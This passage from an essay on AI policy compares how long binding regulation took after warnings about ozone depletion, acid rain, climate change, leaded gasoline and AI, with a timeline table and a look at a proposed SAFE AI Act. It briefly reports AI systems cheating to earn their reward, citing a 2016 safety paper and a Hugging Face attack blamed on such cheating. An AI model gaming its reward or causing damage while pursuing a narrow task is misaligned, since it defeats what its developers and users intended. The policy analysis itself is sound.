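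Pessimists could still reply that being alarmed is easier than acting. The break-ins greatly increased concern and changed how companies test and train their models, but they have not yet led to any binding rules. The EU and California had adopted theirs earlier, based on forecasts and laboratory evidence. So far, the binding rules for AI have come from anticipatory prevention, which pessimists consider the less likely route to regulation.

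### AI's place among the earlier cases

How quickly the world has responded to AI depends on which warning counts as the first. The 2023 statement is the most famous, but it did not explain how a catastrophe would happen. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei and five colleagues published in 2016, described how an AI system might cheat to earn its reward or cause damage while pursuing a narrow task. Other researchers could test those claims, so the paper better fits the definition of a first credible warning. Ten years later, OpenAI named the same kind of cheating as a main cause of the Hugging Face attack.

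The table gives the number of years from the first warning to each stage.

| Danger and year of warning | International agreement without specific limits | First binding rule, national or wider | Measures that match the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone depletion, 1974 | 11 | 4 | About 20 |
| Acid rain, 1967 | 12 | 18 | About 30 |
| Climate change, 1979 | 13 | 11 | None after 47 |
| Leaded gasoline in the United States, 1925 | Not applicable | 48 | About 60 |
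| AI, counting from 2016 | 7 | 9 | None after 10 |
| AI, counting from 2023 | Less than 1 | 2 | None after 3 |

Even counting from the earlier date, only the ozone warning led to a binding rule sooner than the AI warnings did. But first rules are usually weak. After the first ban on CFC sprays, countries took about 16 more years to bring in adequate controls. If adequate AI rules took as long after August 2025, they would arrive around 2041.

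Even the strongest current proposal, the SAFE AI Act, might come late. Its emergency powers to halt AI development would take effect almost at once, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the Act in January 2027, those measures would begin in mid-2028, only a few months before late 2028, the median date for superintelligence that Jaffe and Sherburn got by extending the recent trend.
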